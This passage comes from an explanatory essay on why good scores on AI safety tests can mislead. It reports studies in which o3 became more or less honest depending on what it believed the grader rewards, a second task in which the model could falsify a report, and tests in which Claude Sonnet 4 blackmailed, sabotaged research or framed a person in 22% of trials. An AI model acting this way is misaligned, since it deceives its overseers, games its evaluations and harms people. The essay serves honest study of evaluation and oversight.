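| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
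| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who saw only the late version's 9% would have thought it much more honest than the early one. But when the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader, they found that its honesty depended heavily on those beliefs. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. This is limited but useful evidence about mechanism. The researchers changed a suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it, but they did not find the parts of the network responsible.

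Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and do not claim that every model trained this way seeks reward. The trend was weaker on some of these tasks than on others. They cannot rule out that the invented documents changed the models in other ways, or that something they did not test, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, has more influence than the grader. They also warn that if the method found nothing in a new model, the documents may simply not have worked.

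#### Training on cases like the test

A good score also loses value as evidence when developers train a model on cases like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of trials.

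Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also gave ethical reasons for its choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

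In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI never had to act in a dilemma of its own, but training on these examples also reduced the rate to about 1%, with 1/28 as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an older version of the audit.

By Bayes' rule, the same 1% result can be stronger or weaker evidence of good behaviour, depending on how the model was trained. If training on similar cases teaches even badly behaved models to pass, passing hardly changes the odds that a model behaves well. A model trained only to give advice has had less chance to learn the test's right answers, so passing is better evidence that its behaviour has changed generally.

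Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about how general the change is. They write that their audits cannot rule out situations in which a model would take catastrophic action on its own, and that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models and do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

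*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that examples of good behaviour do not by themselves determine what a model learns from them. It reports that two models given identical training on such examples can acquire different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. Someone who inspected only the examples could not tell which values a model had acquired.

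Keeping some tests out of training makes a track record better evidence, but only about situations like those tested. An audit of 1,000 independent situations without a failure would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate in situations of that kind, at 95% confidence. It would set no bound for situations where the inputs indicate that no one is grading the model. An audit also becomes less informative with reuse. If developers try fifty training methods and keep the one with the best audit score, they have partly selected for passing that audit, and they need new situations to test the chosen model.
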